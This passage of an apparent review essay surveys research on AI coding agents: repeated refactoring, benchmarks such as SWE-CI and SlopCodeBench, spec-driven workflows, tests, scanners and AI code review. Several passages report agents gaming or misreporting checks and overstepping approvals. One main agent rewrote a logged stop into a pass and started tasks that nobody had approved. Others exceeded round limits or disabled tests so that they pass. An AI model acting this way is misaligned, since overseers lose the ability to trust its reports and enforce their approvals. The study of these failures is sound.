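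With the hard constraints, the system completed 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% without a gate. Abandoning a revision leaves the code unchanged, which can't make it less secure. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making fewer changes. Some of the locking rules were written for the kinds of task in the test, such as database queries and file paths, and may work less well on other code.

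### Asking for changes when none are needed

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models over ten rounds of revision. They gave 60 clean Java programs to Codex, running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and to Claude Code, running Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. In every round, a simulated user asked for more refactoring without saying what to change.

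Most of the improvement came in the first round, when complexity, code smells and estimated technical debt dropped sharply. Later rounds added code and made the classes more dependent on one another, with little further gain. The agents made no changes in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. On the 50 shortest programs, Opus 4.8 stopped making changes after about three rounds on average, sooner than any other model. When the requests continued, it started editing again and changed 6.7 times as many lines as the original programs contained. GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 classes or methods per program.

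Jiang and colleagues made the user unreasonable on purpose, and a human programmer whose boss asked for the same thing ten times might also start moving code around. But an automated loop with no stopping rule repeats its requests in the same way. More detailed requests, modelled on those of experienced developers, led to more rewriting before the first stop.

### Agents that extend their own code

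*SWE-CI* (2026), by Chen, Xu and colleagues, is a benchmark built from the histories of 68 Python projects. The team is different from the one behind SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, and some of its members work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the 20 tested. In each of the 100 tasks, agents start from an old version of a project and work towards one that is, on average, 233 days newer. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code without being able to run tests. This repeats until all the tests pass, for at most 20 rounds. The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

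Most of the progress came in the first four rounds. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, which is a change that breaks a previously passing test. Only two Claude Opus models got through more than half without one. This measure is strict, since an agent that broke something in 7% of its rounds would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time (0.93^20). Stronger models also finished in fewer rounds, which gave them fewer chances to break anything. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. There is no figure for how often the human developers broke tests over the same period.

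In SWE-CI, agents start with a structure that people designed, but in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) they extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification, and at each later one it receives a new specification and extends the program. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds the whole tool around Python will have to rewrite much of it. Agents never see the tests, and they start each checkpoint with the code but no memory of the earlier conversation.

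None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover the specification's explicit requirements, at 67% of checkpoints. Nobody has published human results on the same problems.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. They give each function a weight equal to its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with complexity 12 and 16 lines weighs 12 × 4 = 48. If the rest of the program is ten small functions that weigh 4 each, its erosion is 48 ÷ 88,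 or 55%.

Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written Python projects. It increased in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects' histories. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose, meaning it had more duplicated or wasteful lines. That gap is partly a result of how verbosity was measured, since Orlanski and colleagues wrote many of the detection rules to match habits they had seen in agents. The speed of decline is also hard to compare, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a step in a project's history can be any size.

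Later models have improved the scores only a little. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists results in *SlopCode Bench* for models up to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, 16.3% (32 checkpoints). Its erosion was 0.56 at the highest effort setting, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.49, but its code was half as verbose.

Better instructions improved the code much more than newer models did. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents which wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human projects. Its code started out better but still usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of a problem. But GPT-5.5 solved fewer checkpoints with these instructions, 18 instead of 29.

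## Specifications and architectural plans written before the code

The agents in SlopCodeBench received a written specification at every checkpoint, but in most runs the complexity of their code still accumulated in a few functions. Those specifications described what the program should do and left its structure to the agent. Specification-driven development usually adds a plan for how to build the feature and has a person approve both documents before an agent writes any code.

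### One small feature from request to merge

*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for programmers, divides the work into four phases: specify, plan, implement and validate. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro lead users through similar phases. Here is an invented example of how the online shop's rate limiter might go through the four phases.

In the first phase, a developer types "limit each customer to sixty requests a minute". The agent asks about whatever the request left open and drafts a specification:

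1. A customer can send 60 requests in any 60 seconds.
2. The next request gets an error message with the time to try again.
3. Staff accounts have no limit.
4. The limit covers all three servers together.
5. If the system can't read the counts, it lets the request through.
6. Visitors who haven't logged in are out of scope.

The fifth line covers whether to accept or refuse requests when the counter fails. Without a specification, the agent would probably make that choice without telling anyone. Accepting requests keeps the shop open, while refusing them protects the servers. Neither choice is a bug, so someone who knows the business should decide. The developer corrects the draft specification and approves it.

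Next, the agent drafts a plan:

- Store the counts in the cache that the three servers already share.
- Put the check in the existing request filter, before any ordering code runs.
- Use the customer module's existing function to recognise staff.
- Add no new libraries, and change only the filter, its settings and its tests.

A second approval follows, in effect a small architectural review, where a colleague could catch a design that keeps a separate count on each server before anyone builds on it.

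In the third phase, the agent splits the plan into small tasks and carries them out one at a time, so a person can check each piece. Validation then compares the result with the specification. One test sends sixty-one requests spread over the three servers, and another switches off the cache. If a test fails, the team decides whether the code or the specification is wrong and corrects it. A person approves the finished change before it goes into the main code.

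Teams differ in what they do with the specification after writing the code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels. Spec-first teams write the specification before the code and may then throw it away. Spec-anchored teams keep it and update it whenever the behaviour changes. Under spec-as-source, people edit only the specification and a tool regenerates the code. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that the tools often left it unclear how to maintain the specifications.

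### Design faults that pass the tests

Tests check what code does, so code can pass them however it is structured. Suppose the agent builds the rate limiter without a plan. It may write its own function for recognising staff because it hasn't found the one in the customer module. If the shop starts counting contractors as staff a year later, a programmer will update the customer module, but the rate limiter will still limit contractors. The agent may also bypass the customer module and read its database directly, which works until someone reorganises the database. Or it may install a rate-limiting library, which saves forty lines of code but gives the shop another outside product to keep secure. A reviewer who knows the system could spot any of these problems on the day of the change, when they are easy to fix.

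*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a plausible reason why agents make such mistakes. A model works from the code and text in its prompt, which may not show properties of the whole system. A person new to the project has the same problem but can usually ask colleagues.

*Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (Marri, 2026) proposes that a team write a "constitution", a list of rules that every specification and plan must follow. One rule might be that code handling web requests must not access the database directly. A script can enforce some rules, such as a ban on new libraries, but a rule against duplicate functions usually needs a reviewer, because two functions can do the same job with different code.

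*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) summarises a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running the 2025 model GLM-4.6, attempted 76 scenarios in two versions. It never went beyond the task when the request ended with a statement of what was allowed and what was out of scope, but it did in 17.1% of runs without that statement. Writing "change only these files" into a plan therefore seems worthwhile, although agents don't always follow written rules.

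Agents do less well when they must follow many rules at once. ANCHOR, an October 2026 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, sets constraints on which files to change, the order of steps, validation, tool use and reporting. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it met every scored constraint in only 19.0% of tasks. If constraints are independent and an agent meets each one 70% of the time, it will meet all of them in about 17% of tasks with five constraints (0.7⁵) and about 3% of tasks with ten.

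Marri similarly reports that Claude complied with 78% of the rules when its prompt included all 15, and with 96% when the prompt included only the three to five relevant to the task. Marri doesn't give the number of trials.

None of these tests covers duplicated logic or module boundaries, and none compares projects with and without an architectural review. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from FrontierCode, where only the maintainer's own criteria caught Claude Opus 4.8's misrouted warnings. Agents' code clearly contains problems that an architectural review could find, but it is unknown how much a review improves the code or how much of reviewers' time it takes.

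### What practitioners report

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of how people use specifications with agents. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, eight of whom had built specification tools. They also coded 154 Reddit posts and comments and analysed 266 active, popular repositories. Google, which sells coding agents, helped fund the work.

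Most practitioners found that agents worked more reliably from a specification, with less rework and less supervision. But models were improving at the same time, so the practitioners couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the specifications. One Reddit poster, whose team had used specifications for months, wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." That team's runs with specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long.

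People mostly wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for bug fixes, one-off scripts and urgent repairs. Comparing code written with and without specifications would therefore also mean comparing different kinds of work.

Human approval is often weaker than the workflow suggests. Most of the interviewees who used tools built by others, or their own private workflows, read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specifications, although people may have discussed them elsewhere. Reading all the specifications in a typical project would take about an hour, since there were 19 of about 670 words each, or roughly 13,000 words.

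Specifications and code can diverge in two ways. Suppose the shop's specification sets the limit at sixty requests. If the agent builds a limit of a hundred, it has departed from the specification. If the team later raises the limit to a hundred and forgets to update the specification, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can find the mismatch, but a person has to decide which one is right.

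Most specifications contain details that make them go out of date faster. Users of OpenSpec and Spec Kit, the two most common tools in the sample, are instructed to describe what to build and leave out how. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 documents and estimated that 77.6% of specifications include implementation detail anyway. Of those, 75% name classes, functions, files or library versions, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Interviewees sensibly added such detail because agents can't guess a company's internal conventions.

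The repositories can't show how many specifications are out of date. Only one commit is recorded for 81.5% of the files, but that isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. OpenSpec, which accounts for 78.4% of the sample, moves each completed change to an archive folder, and a file's commit count restarts when it moves.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a specification may come from making the developer work out what they want, whether or not the agent reads it. They propose an experiment with three conditions: the agent gets the specification, the developer writes one but withholds it from the agent, or nobody writes one. If the first two conditions produced equally good results, a few minutes of planning might replace most of the documents.

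### The logs of a gated workflow

Approval gates help only if something enforces them. In November 2026, Abdo and Brom published an analysis of the logs of their own workflow, in which the model carries out nearly all the controls. The workflow runs in Claude Code, almost entirely on Claude Opus 5. The user must approve a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list in turn, and a reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. A main agent then gives each task to a new agent, which may change only the files that the task names. After every block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with its state at the start of the round and must stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

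The logs cover nine features in seven projects, of which only four produced software. The others were books, a research dossier and the paper itself. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

The main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a cloud-storage program that was syncing the folder, and only one came from an agent working on a task. The rest were mainly changes the main agent had made at the users' request. The main agent stopped work in four cases, three of them because of the cloud-storage program. The true number is higher, because Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes the main agent had logged as clean.

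The agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their files. The main agent, which judged its own checks, was less reliable. Once it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. In a book project, the main agent took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace a chapter's figures and added four tasks to a list that the users had already approved. The reviewer agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited those tasks and started work within two minutes, and the users later had the replacement undone.

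The reviewer found a problem serious enough to block progress in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. The most common problems were technical claims without proof and acceptance criteria too subjective to check. The reviewer called a document clean in only 5 of 111 reports, and nobody checked how many of its findings were real, so it is unclear whether first drafts by AI usually have such problems.

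Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs. They had no comparison group and did not measure code quality, so the study can't show that the gates improved anything. It does show that a gate can fail silently when the model it constrains also operates it. They recommend that ordinary software run the checks and impose the stops, but they have not tested this. Dhruv and colleagues, whom they cite, have some evidence for it. When only a prompt limited the rounds of work, agents exceeded the limit, and one reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30.

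### Where the 73% and 50% figures come from

The best-known figure for the practice is Marri's 73% reduction in security defects. One developer built the same small banking application twice with Claude, once under a constitution of 15 security rules and once without it. Static analysis and manual review found 3 defects in the version built with the constitution and 11 in the other.

The comparison covers only one pair of programs, and Marri, who invented the method, also ran the evaluation. If the 14 weaknesses had been equally likely to appear in either version, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 6% of the time. The paper doesn't give the order of the two builds, which matters because a developer who has already written an application knows where its problems are. The baseline was vibe coding, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with writing code by hand.

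Marri also describes the rules as making code secure "by construction", but the paper's own examples suggest otherwise. Under the constitution, Claude still wrote code that let an attacker alter a database query, logged customers' passwords, let any user view any account, and accepted transfers of negative amounts. A later check against the rules caught these flaws, and Claude rewrote the code. The rules gave that check something to enforce, but the check may account for most of the improvement in security. Even the corrected account lookup returns different errors for an account that doesn't exist and one that belongs to someone else, which would help an attacker find real account numbers.

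In the same study, the version with rules reached its first secure build in four days instead of nine. The developer spent the whole first week on rules, specifications and planning, so the four days can't include that work.

The figure came to seem better supported as others repeated it. Alenezi's abstract refers to "enterprise studies reporting a 73% reduction in security defects", but the figure comes from one developer's two programs.

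The claim of up to 50% fewer errors has even less evidence behind it. Piskala attributes it to "controlled studies" and cites two articles, but neither contains the 50% figure or a controlled study. Red Hat, which sells AI development software, published *How spec-driven development improves AI coding quality* (2025). The article sets a goal of 95% accuracy on the first attempt and suggests that readers time the two methods for themselves. InfoQ's *Spec Driven Development* explains the approach and its costs.

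Other 50% figures measure different things. Alenezi's is a reduction in time to market. The consultancy EY claims in *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?* that specifications cut delivery times by up to 50% "and defects by 40", but gives no unit for the 40.

Hill's 2026 working paper, *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?*, is a much larger attempt to test such claims, using 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. Agarwal and colleagues describe its method but not its results. Hill identifies specification-driven work through signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the pull request description. But an issue can be a one-line bug report written years before coding agents existed. The study therefore measures how well developers document their changes more than whether an agent worked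 from an approved specification.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), by Claudino and colleagues, gets closer to an answer by scoring the specifications themselves. It compares projects in the top and bottom thirds for specification quality, using SonarQube results for 100 repositories and bug-fix commits for 109. Both comparisons may be confounded, since developers who write careful specifications probably also write careful tests.

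### Cost, staleness and weak links to the code

The argument for specifications doesn't depend on those figures. In Piskala's example, a developer asks an agent to "add photo sharing to my app". The agent has to guess the file types, the size limit, where to store the photos and who can delete them. Two sentences of specification would settle all four. A written specification also outlasts the chat session, so a colleague or the next agent can find out what the first developer wanted. Some interviewees in Agarwal and colleagues' study valued this, including one whose product owner could finally see what the developers were doing.

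Software engineers have made similar arguments for five decades, but three difficulties have limited the practice: specifications take a lot of work to write, they become outdated, and they are hard to connect to the code that implements them.

Agents can draft a specification in minutes from ordinary language, which supporters say removes most of the effort, but someone still has to read and correct the draft. In *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer at the consultancy Scott Logic describes rebuilding a feature of a hobby app with Spec Kit and encountering "a sea of markdown documents", long waits and unexpected friction. *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026), from the software firm OrangeLoops, describes a trial in which generating the code took about two hours and testing and stabilising it took four days. Neither trial had a comparison group, and later tools may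 be less cumbersome. The effort is easiest to justify for large features, where a misunderstanding can waste days, and that is where most practitioners use specifications.

Outdated documents may be a bigger problem now than they were before coding agents. A person who notices that an old document contradicts the code usually trusts the code. Xu and Wu, cited by Abdo and Brom, tested Claude Code and Codex in 320 runs with outdated instruction files. Without a corrective instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the old file instead of the existing code. Xu and Wu propose fixing this with a one-sentence instruction.

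The usual reply is that agents can update the specification along with the code. The insurer GEICO, which supports the practice, says in *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* that changing the specification first is the hardest discipline to sustain. A team can avoid the problem by discarding the specification once the feature is finished, but it then loses the record of what it wanted. Spec-as-source also avoids the problem, but the team must trust the tool to regenerate working code every time. Piskala thinks this is practical only where such trust already exists, as in car engine software, where certified tools generate code from engineers' models.

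The best way to strengthen the weak link between a specification and its code is to turn each line of the specification into a check. InfoQ's sample specification for an ordering service requires a quantity above zero, and a tool can generate code that rejects an order for −1 items. A line such as "sixty requests in any 60 seconds" is just as easy to test, but "use the existing function to recognise staff" is harder. Several different programs can also satisfy an ambiguous line. These checks can't show that the specification itself is wrong. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three.

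A specification can still help where no tests exist. In a case report by Abenhaim, which Abdo and Brom summarise, an agent restructured 189 files in a codebase of 717,725 lines, with no tests or human code review to check the result. The agent wrote a specification, revised it against the code in 14 rounds, made the change, and then checked the code against the frozen specification in 17 more. The 31 rounds fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. That count includes only the defects the process found, so it doesn't show how many remained.

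Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a person write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished code must meet, even if agents produce everything else. Most interviewees who set those criteria or reviewed the agent's tests did not describe verification as a problem, while many of the others found it difficult or impossible. The first group may have had systems that were easier to check, but writing six lines of criteria for a rate limiter takes little effort compared with reading all its code.

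## Tests, automatic checks and review of generated code

Once someone has approved the acceptance criteria for a rate limiter, the team still has to find out whether the code meets them. Writers on AI coding recommend tests, automatic checks and review much more often than anyone evaluates them. In their literature review on vibe coding, Siddeeq and colleagues counted 272 mentions of safeguards. Sources only recommended 149 of them and described another 85 in use. The other 38, from 32 sources, came with an evaluation:

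| Safeguard | Evaluations | Helped | Mixed | Failed | No separate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and automatic checks | 22 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Human review | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Restricted environment for running code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the four failures, a static analyser missed a recursion fault, a single scanner gave a misleading picture of security, generated tests made repairs worse, and functional tests passed insecure code. Several of the successes were for whole tools that included the safeguard as one part, so few of the 38 evaluations show the effect of a safeguard alone. Human review has a better record, but 25 of the 32 sources were not peer reviewed, and many of them were reports on a tool or system.

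### Tests written before the code

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test, runs it to see it fail, and then writes code until it passes. For the rate limiter, the test that sends sixty-one requests fails at first because there is no limiter yet. If it passed, it would not be testing the limiter. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore separates systems that are only described as test-first from those that run the test and check that it fails because the feature is missing.

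There is good evidence that the order matters when one model writes both the tests and the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026, *On the risk of coding before testing*) had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, solve Python problems ten times each. For each problem they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest reference tests, then asked the models to write tests. Tests written from the problem description alone caught 25% of the faults. Tests written with the faulty code in view caught only about 14%, and asking the models to reason step by step did not help. The models probably treated the code's behaviour as correct and wrote tests that expected it. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect.

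Test feedback can help a lot when the tests are reliable. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a short request, such as "a shopping website", into acceptance tests that the user can review. Each test lists clicks and entries in order, with the expected result. A coding agent builds the site, then a testing agent operates it in a browser and reports failures, such as a login form with no submit button. Across 20 web applications, the system raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points when the models were capable enough. A weaker model improved only after a stronger tester replaced its own unreliable feedback.

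The comparison group had no testing loop, so the gain comes from both the tests and the extra rounds of repair. In most configurations, the most economical approach was to have the agent build the whole site before running any tests. This suggests that having good tests matters more than working through them one feature at a time.

Telling an agent to work test-first is much easier than building such a system, but it may not help. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and measured the share of the projects' existing tests that its changes broke. With test-first instructions, the share rose from 6.1% to 9.9%. When the agent also got a list of the tests connected to each file, the share fell to 1.8%. Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check, and that instructions about procedure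 can do harm.

Their breakdown by task makes me doubt both effects.

Five of the 100 tasks account for most of the broken tests. The agent with default instructions broke all 322 existing tests on one of them, and the agent with test-first instructions broke every test on four. A change that breaks every test has probably just stopped the program from loading. The agent with the list submitted no change for four of the five tasks, so it could not break any tests there.

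| | Default instructions | Test-first instructions | Test-first plus list of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| The same without the five tasks | 156 of 8,491 (1.8%) | 112 of 7,035 (1.6%) | 143 of 8,214 (1.7%) |
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 31 | 31 | 29 |

In all three conditions, about a third of the submitted changes broke at least one test. So for a small model, the experiment is weak evidence for either claim.

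A person can also help by checking the tests. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment with TiCoder, a system that proposes test cases for the user to confirm or reject before it writes any code. Five such exchanges raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 46 percentage points.

### Tests that an agent writes for its own code

Usually no one checks the tests an agent writes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls this "circular validation" and cites a study by Fawzy and colleagues in which 10% of practitioners handed quality assurance back to the same AI. Agent-written tests can still expose unusual cases and help locate a fault, but a test with a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair, according to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026).

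*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a fix was correct when the agent's own test accepted it. The team, mostly from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, also used Qwen3-Coder 30B and SWE-bench Verified. Only 26.8% of the accepted fixes were correct. Training with a reward for tests that caught wrong fixes raised this to 41.7%.

These percentages depend on how many of the candidate fixes were wrong. After training, the agent's tests rejected 87.4% of wrong fixes. Suppose that only 10 of 100 candidate fixes are right and the tests accept 8 of them. They would also accept 12.6% of the 90 wrong ones, or about 11, so fewer than half of the accepted fixes would be right. Passing the tests is therefore the least reliable sign of a correct fix on hard tasks, where most attempts fail.

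Mohsin and colleagues also had the untrained agent check its own work repeatedly. Between 78% and 85% of these checks did not change the code. After about four rounds the agent had solved 184 of 500 tasks, compared with 189 for a single attempt and 213 for blind retries. A better method was to run the agent's test with and without the fix and give no credit to a test that passed both times. Combined with a search over different parts of the code, this solved 264 tasks in about half as many steps as eight separate attempts, which solved 234. The search may account for some of that gain.

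Agents also tend to use many mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a system that would be slow or awkward to use in a test. A test of the rate limiter might replace the shared cache with a mock that always returns a count of sixty, then check that the limiter refuses the next request. This is a reasonable way to test the refusal, but the test would also pass if the three servers kept separate counts or the limiter could not connect to the real cache.

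*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), which covers 2,168 repositories in 2025, found added mocks in 36% of the agent commits it counted and 26% of the others. Part of the gap could come from differences between projects. For example, teams whose software depends on many outside services may have used more mocks before they had agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that pooling projects confuses how agents write tests with which projects use agents, which can hide or even reverse the real difference. It is also unknown how much work these tests will take to maintain. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) proposes tracking how often developers later rewrite, disable or remove them.

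An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass by deleting or disabling them. Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, cites this behaviour as a reason to keep the checks out of the agent's control. In Hartman's framework, an ordinary program runs the steps in order, the agent can't change the tests during a task, and the tests run on a copy of a real database instead of mocks. Abdo and Brom recommended a similar approach after their main agent altered its own log. Hartman, who works at the data company Databricks, presents the idea that the framework produces better code as an untested hypothesis.

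### Static analysis

A static analyser gives the same result every time and isn't affected by the coding agent's misunderstandings, but it finds only the problems its rules describe. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, tested this on five files from open-source agent projects, most of which control what an agent may do. A quality engineer had listed eight problems in the files, five of them in the four files that contained code. Semgrep, a widely used security scanner, reported nothing in those four files. Ruff, a Python checker, flagged one of the five problems, along with many points of style.

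Ruff flagged one problem, code that catches every error and treats it as a refusal. It detected the pattern but not the consequence: the rest of the program can't distinguish a real refusal from a crash. Another problem was a check for negative values on a number whose formula could never produce one. Neither tool has a rule that works out the range of a formula, so neither flagged the useless check. The scanner gate in Chen and colleagues' revision experiment had a similar limitation.

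Kwon used one set of scanner rules on a few files. A team could write its own rules for some of these patterns.

### AI reviewers

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the two standard measures of an AI reviewer's accuracy. Recall is the share of real problems the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. If a change has four real problems and the reviewer makes ten comments, three of which each identify a different problem, its recall is 75% and its precision is 30%. The other seven comments are false alarms that somebody has to read.

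False alarms were a serious problem in 2025. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found low precision in all the techniques it tested, and some combinations of tool and model averaged more than seven false alarms per pull request. Measured false alarm rates also depend on which faults a benchmark counts as real. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) relies on the comments that human reviewers left on 350 pull requests, so it would not count a real fault that every human missed. Planted bugs avoid this problem but may be easier to find than natural ones. One online article credits the AI reviewer CodeRabbit with catching about 82% of planted bugs, with a false positive rate of 15%. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) quote this claim in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, among the conflicting claims they collected from practitioners.

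In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Of the developers who answered, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their code reviews and 4% thought it had made it worse. But 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often. One interviewee said that some AI comments sound sensible but are wrong, and that code authors introduce new problems by following them.

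### A result that did not replicate

Many teams give their AI reviewer a detailed protocol, and Kwon's experiment shows how easily a small test can make such a protocol look effective. Kwon had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the five files under two conditions. In one, the model followed a structured protocol that covered design, security, interfaces and maintainability, and then required it to challenge its own findings. In the other, it got a one-sentence instruction to find all design and security defects. Kwon counted how many of the engineer's eight problems each review found.

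| | Structured protocol | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| First test, full matches | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| First test, including partial matches | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Re-test, full matches | 6 of 24 (25%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Re-test, including partial matches | 11 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The result of 25% against 0% rests on only two findings. If the two prompts were equally good, two full matches would both come from the same prompt nearly half the time. The first test ran both reviews in one session, with the structured review first, so the second could have drawn on it. The person who scored the results knew which prompt had produced each one.

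For the re-test, Kwon ran every review in a separate session, repeated each condition three times, and had a different company's model score the reviews without being shown the prompt. The advantage shrank to one match in 24, and the unstructured reviews now found both problems that had made the difference in the first test. Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that the unstructured reviewer exaggerated how serious its findings were, because it did not hold up when other graders rated the findings blind.

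Kwon then ran a larger test, with the design and decision rule fixed in advance. It had 184 runs, 16 known problems and two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5. The protocol, at about 54 kilobytes, did slightly worse than the single sentence, finding 7.3 percentage points fewer problems when partial matches were counted (interval 1.0 to 14.6 fewer). Using the larger model increased full matches by 16.7 points (interval 7.3 to 26.0). In this sample, a team would have gained more from a better model than from a longer checklist, although the test can't separate the effect of the protocol's structure from that of its length.

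Marri's comparison of two banking applications has much the same weaknesses as Kwon's first test.

The quality engineer also listed three problems in a document of instructions for an agent. The document broke off partway, its formatting was inconsistent and its examples could not run. The AI reviews found none of these with either prompt, in the first test or the re-test. They did list dozens of points that the engineer had not. Blind graders from three model families judged between 10% and 20% of those points factually wrong and most of the others minor.

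### How professionals check an agent's work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Those they watched mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Two of the developers had plans of more than 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median was about two steps per request.

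Nine of the 13 developers used an agent in their own area of expertise, and all nine read every change carefully. Five of them then had the agent make corrections, so that it kept the full history of the conversation, and four edited the code themselves. To check that the program worked, developers clicked through its interface, ran it or its tests from the command line, or used a debugger. One developer had the agent write tests for every change.

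Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent closely, judged the program by its output and refused some of the packages it tried to install. This is more careful than Karpathy's weekend projects, but it is closer to vibe coding than the paper's title suggests. It also shows a limit of human review, since a person who doesn't know the technology may not be able to judge the code by reading it. (The thirteenth developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the system.)

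In the survey, developers said they changed the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 said they set the requirements or the architecture themselves. Twenty-three described agents as unsuitable for producing code that needs no checking or changes, and five as suitable. Huang and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and AI-related projects on GitHub, and researchers were present for each 45-minute observation, so the habits they saw may be better than usual. The study is good evidence that experienced developers want to stay in control, but much weaker evidence that their checks work, because the researchers did not measure the resulting code.

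### Is review now the bottleneck?

Agents produce changes much faster than people can read them. Kwon gives the example of a programmer who writes 200 lines a day and an agent that writes 2,000. A team that once had time for careful review must then hire more reviewers, read less carefully or merge more slowly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label them, and found this argument throughout. Practitioners also wrote that agents' code looks polished, which leads reviewers to relax, and that nobody can explain why the code is the way it is. The researchers offer these claims as hypotheses because their sources are opinions.

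The best evidence that reviewers are struggling comes from Newman and colleagues' survey. Developers whose experience went back far enough compared their reviews with those before AI-assisted coding:

| | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
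| Authors who can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 40% | 26% |
| Code that ignores the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |

The load has clearly grown, but the code has not become worse in every respect, and descriptions of changes have improved. Respondents answered from memory, and only 9% of the people invited took part, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Still, the pattern fits data from Faros AI, in which greater AI use went with longer reviews.

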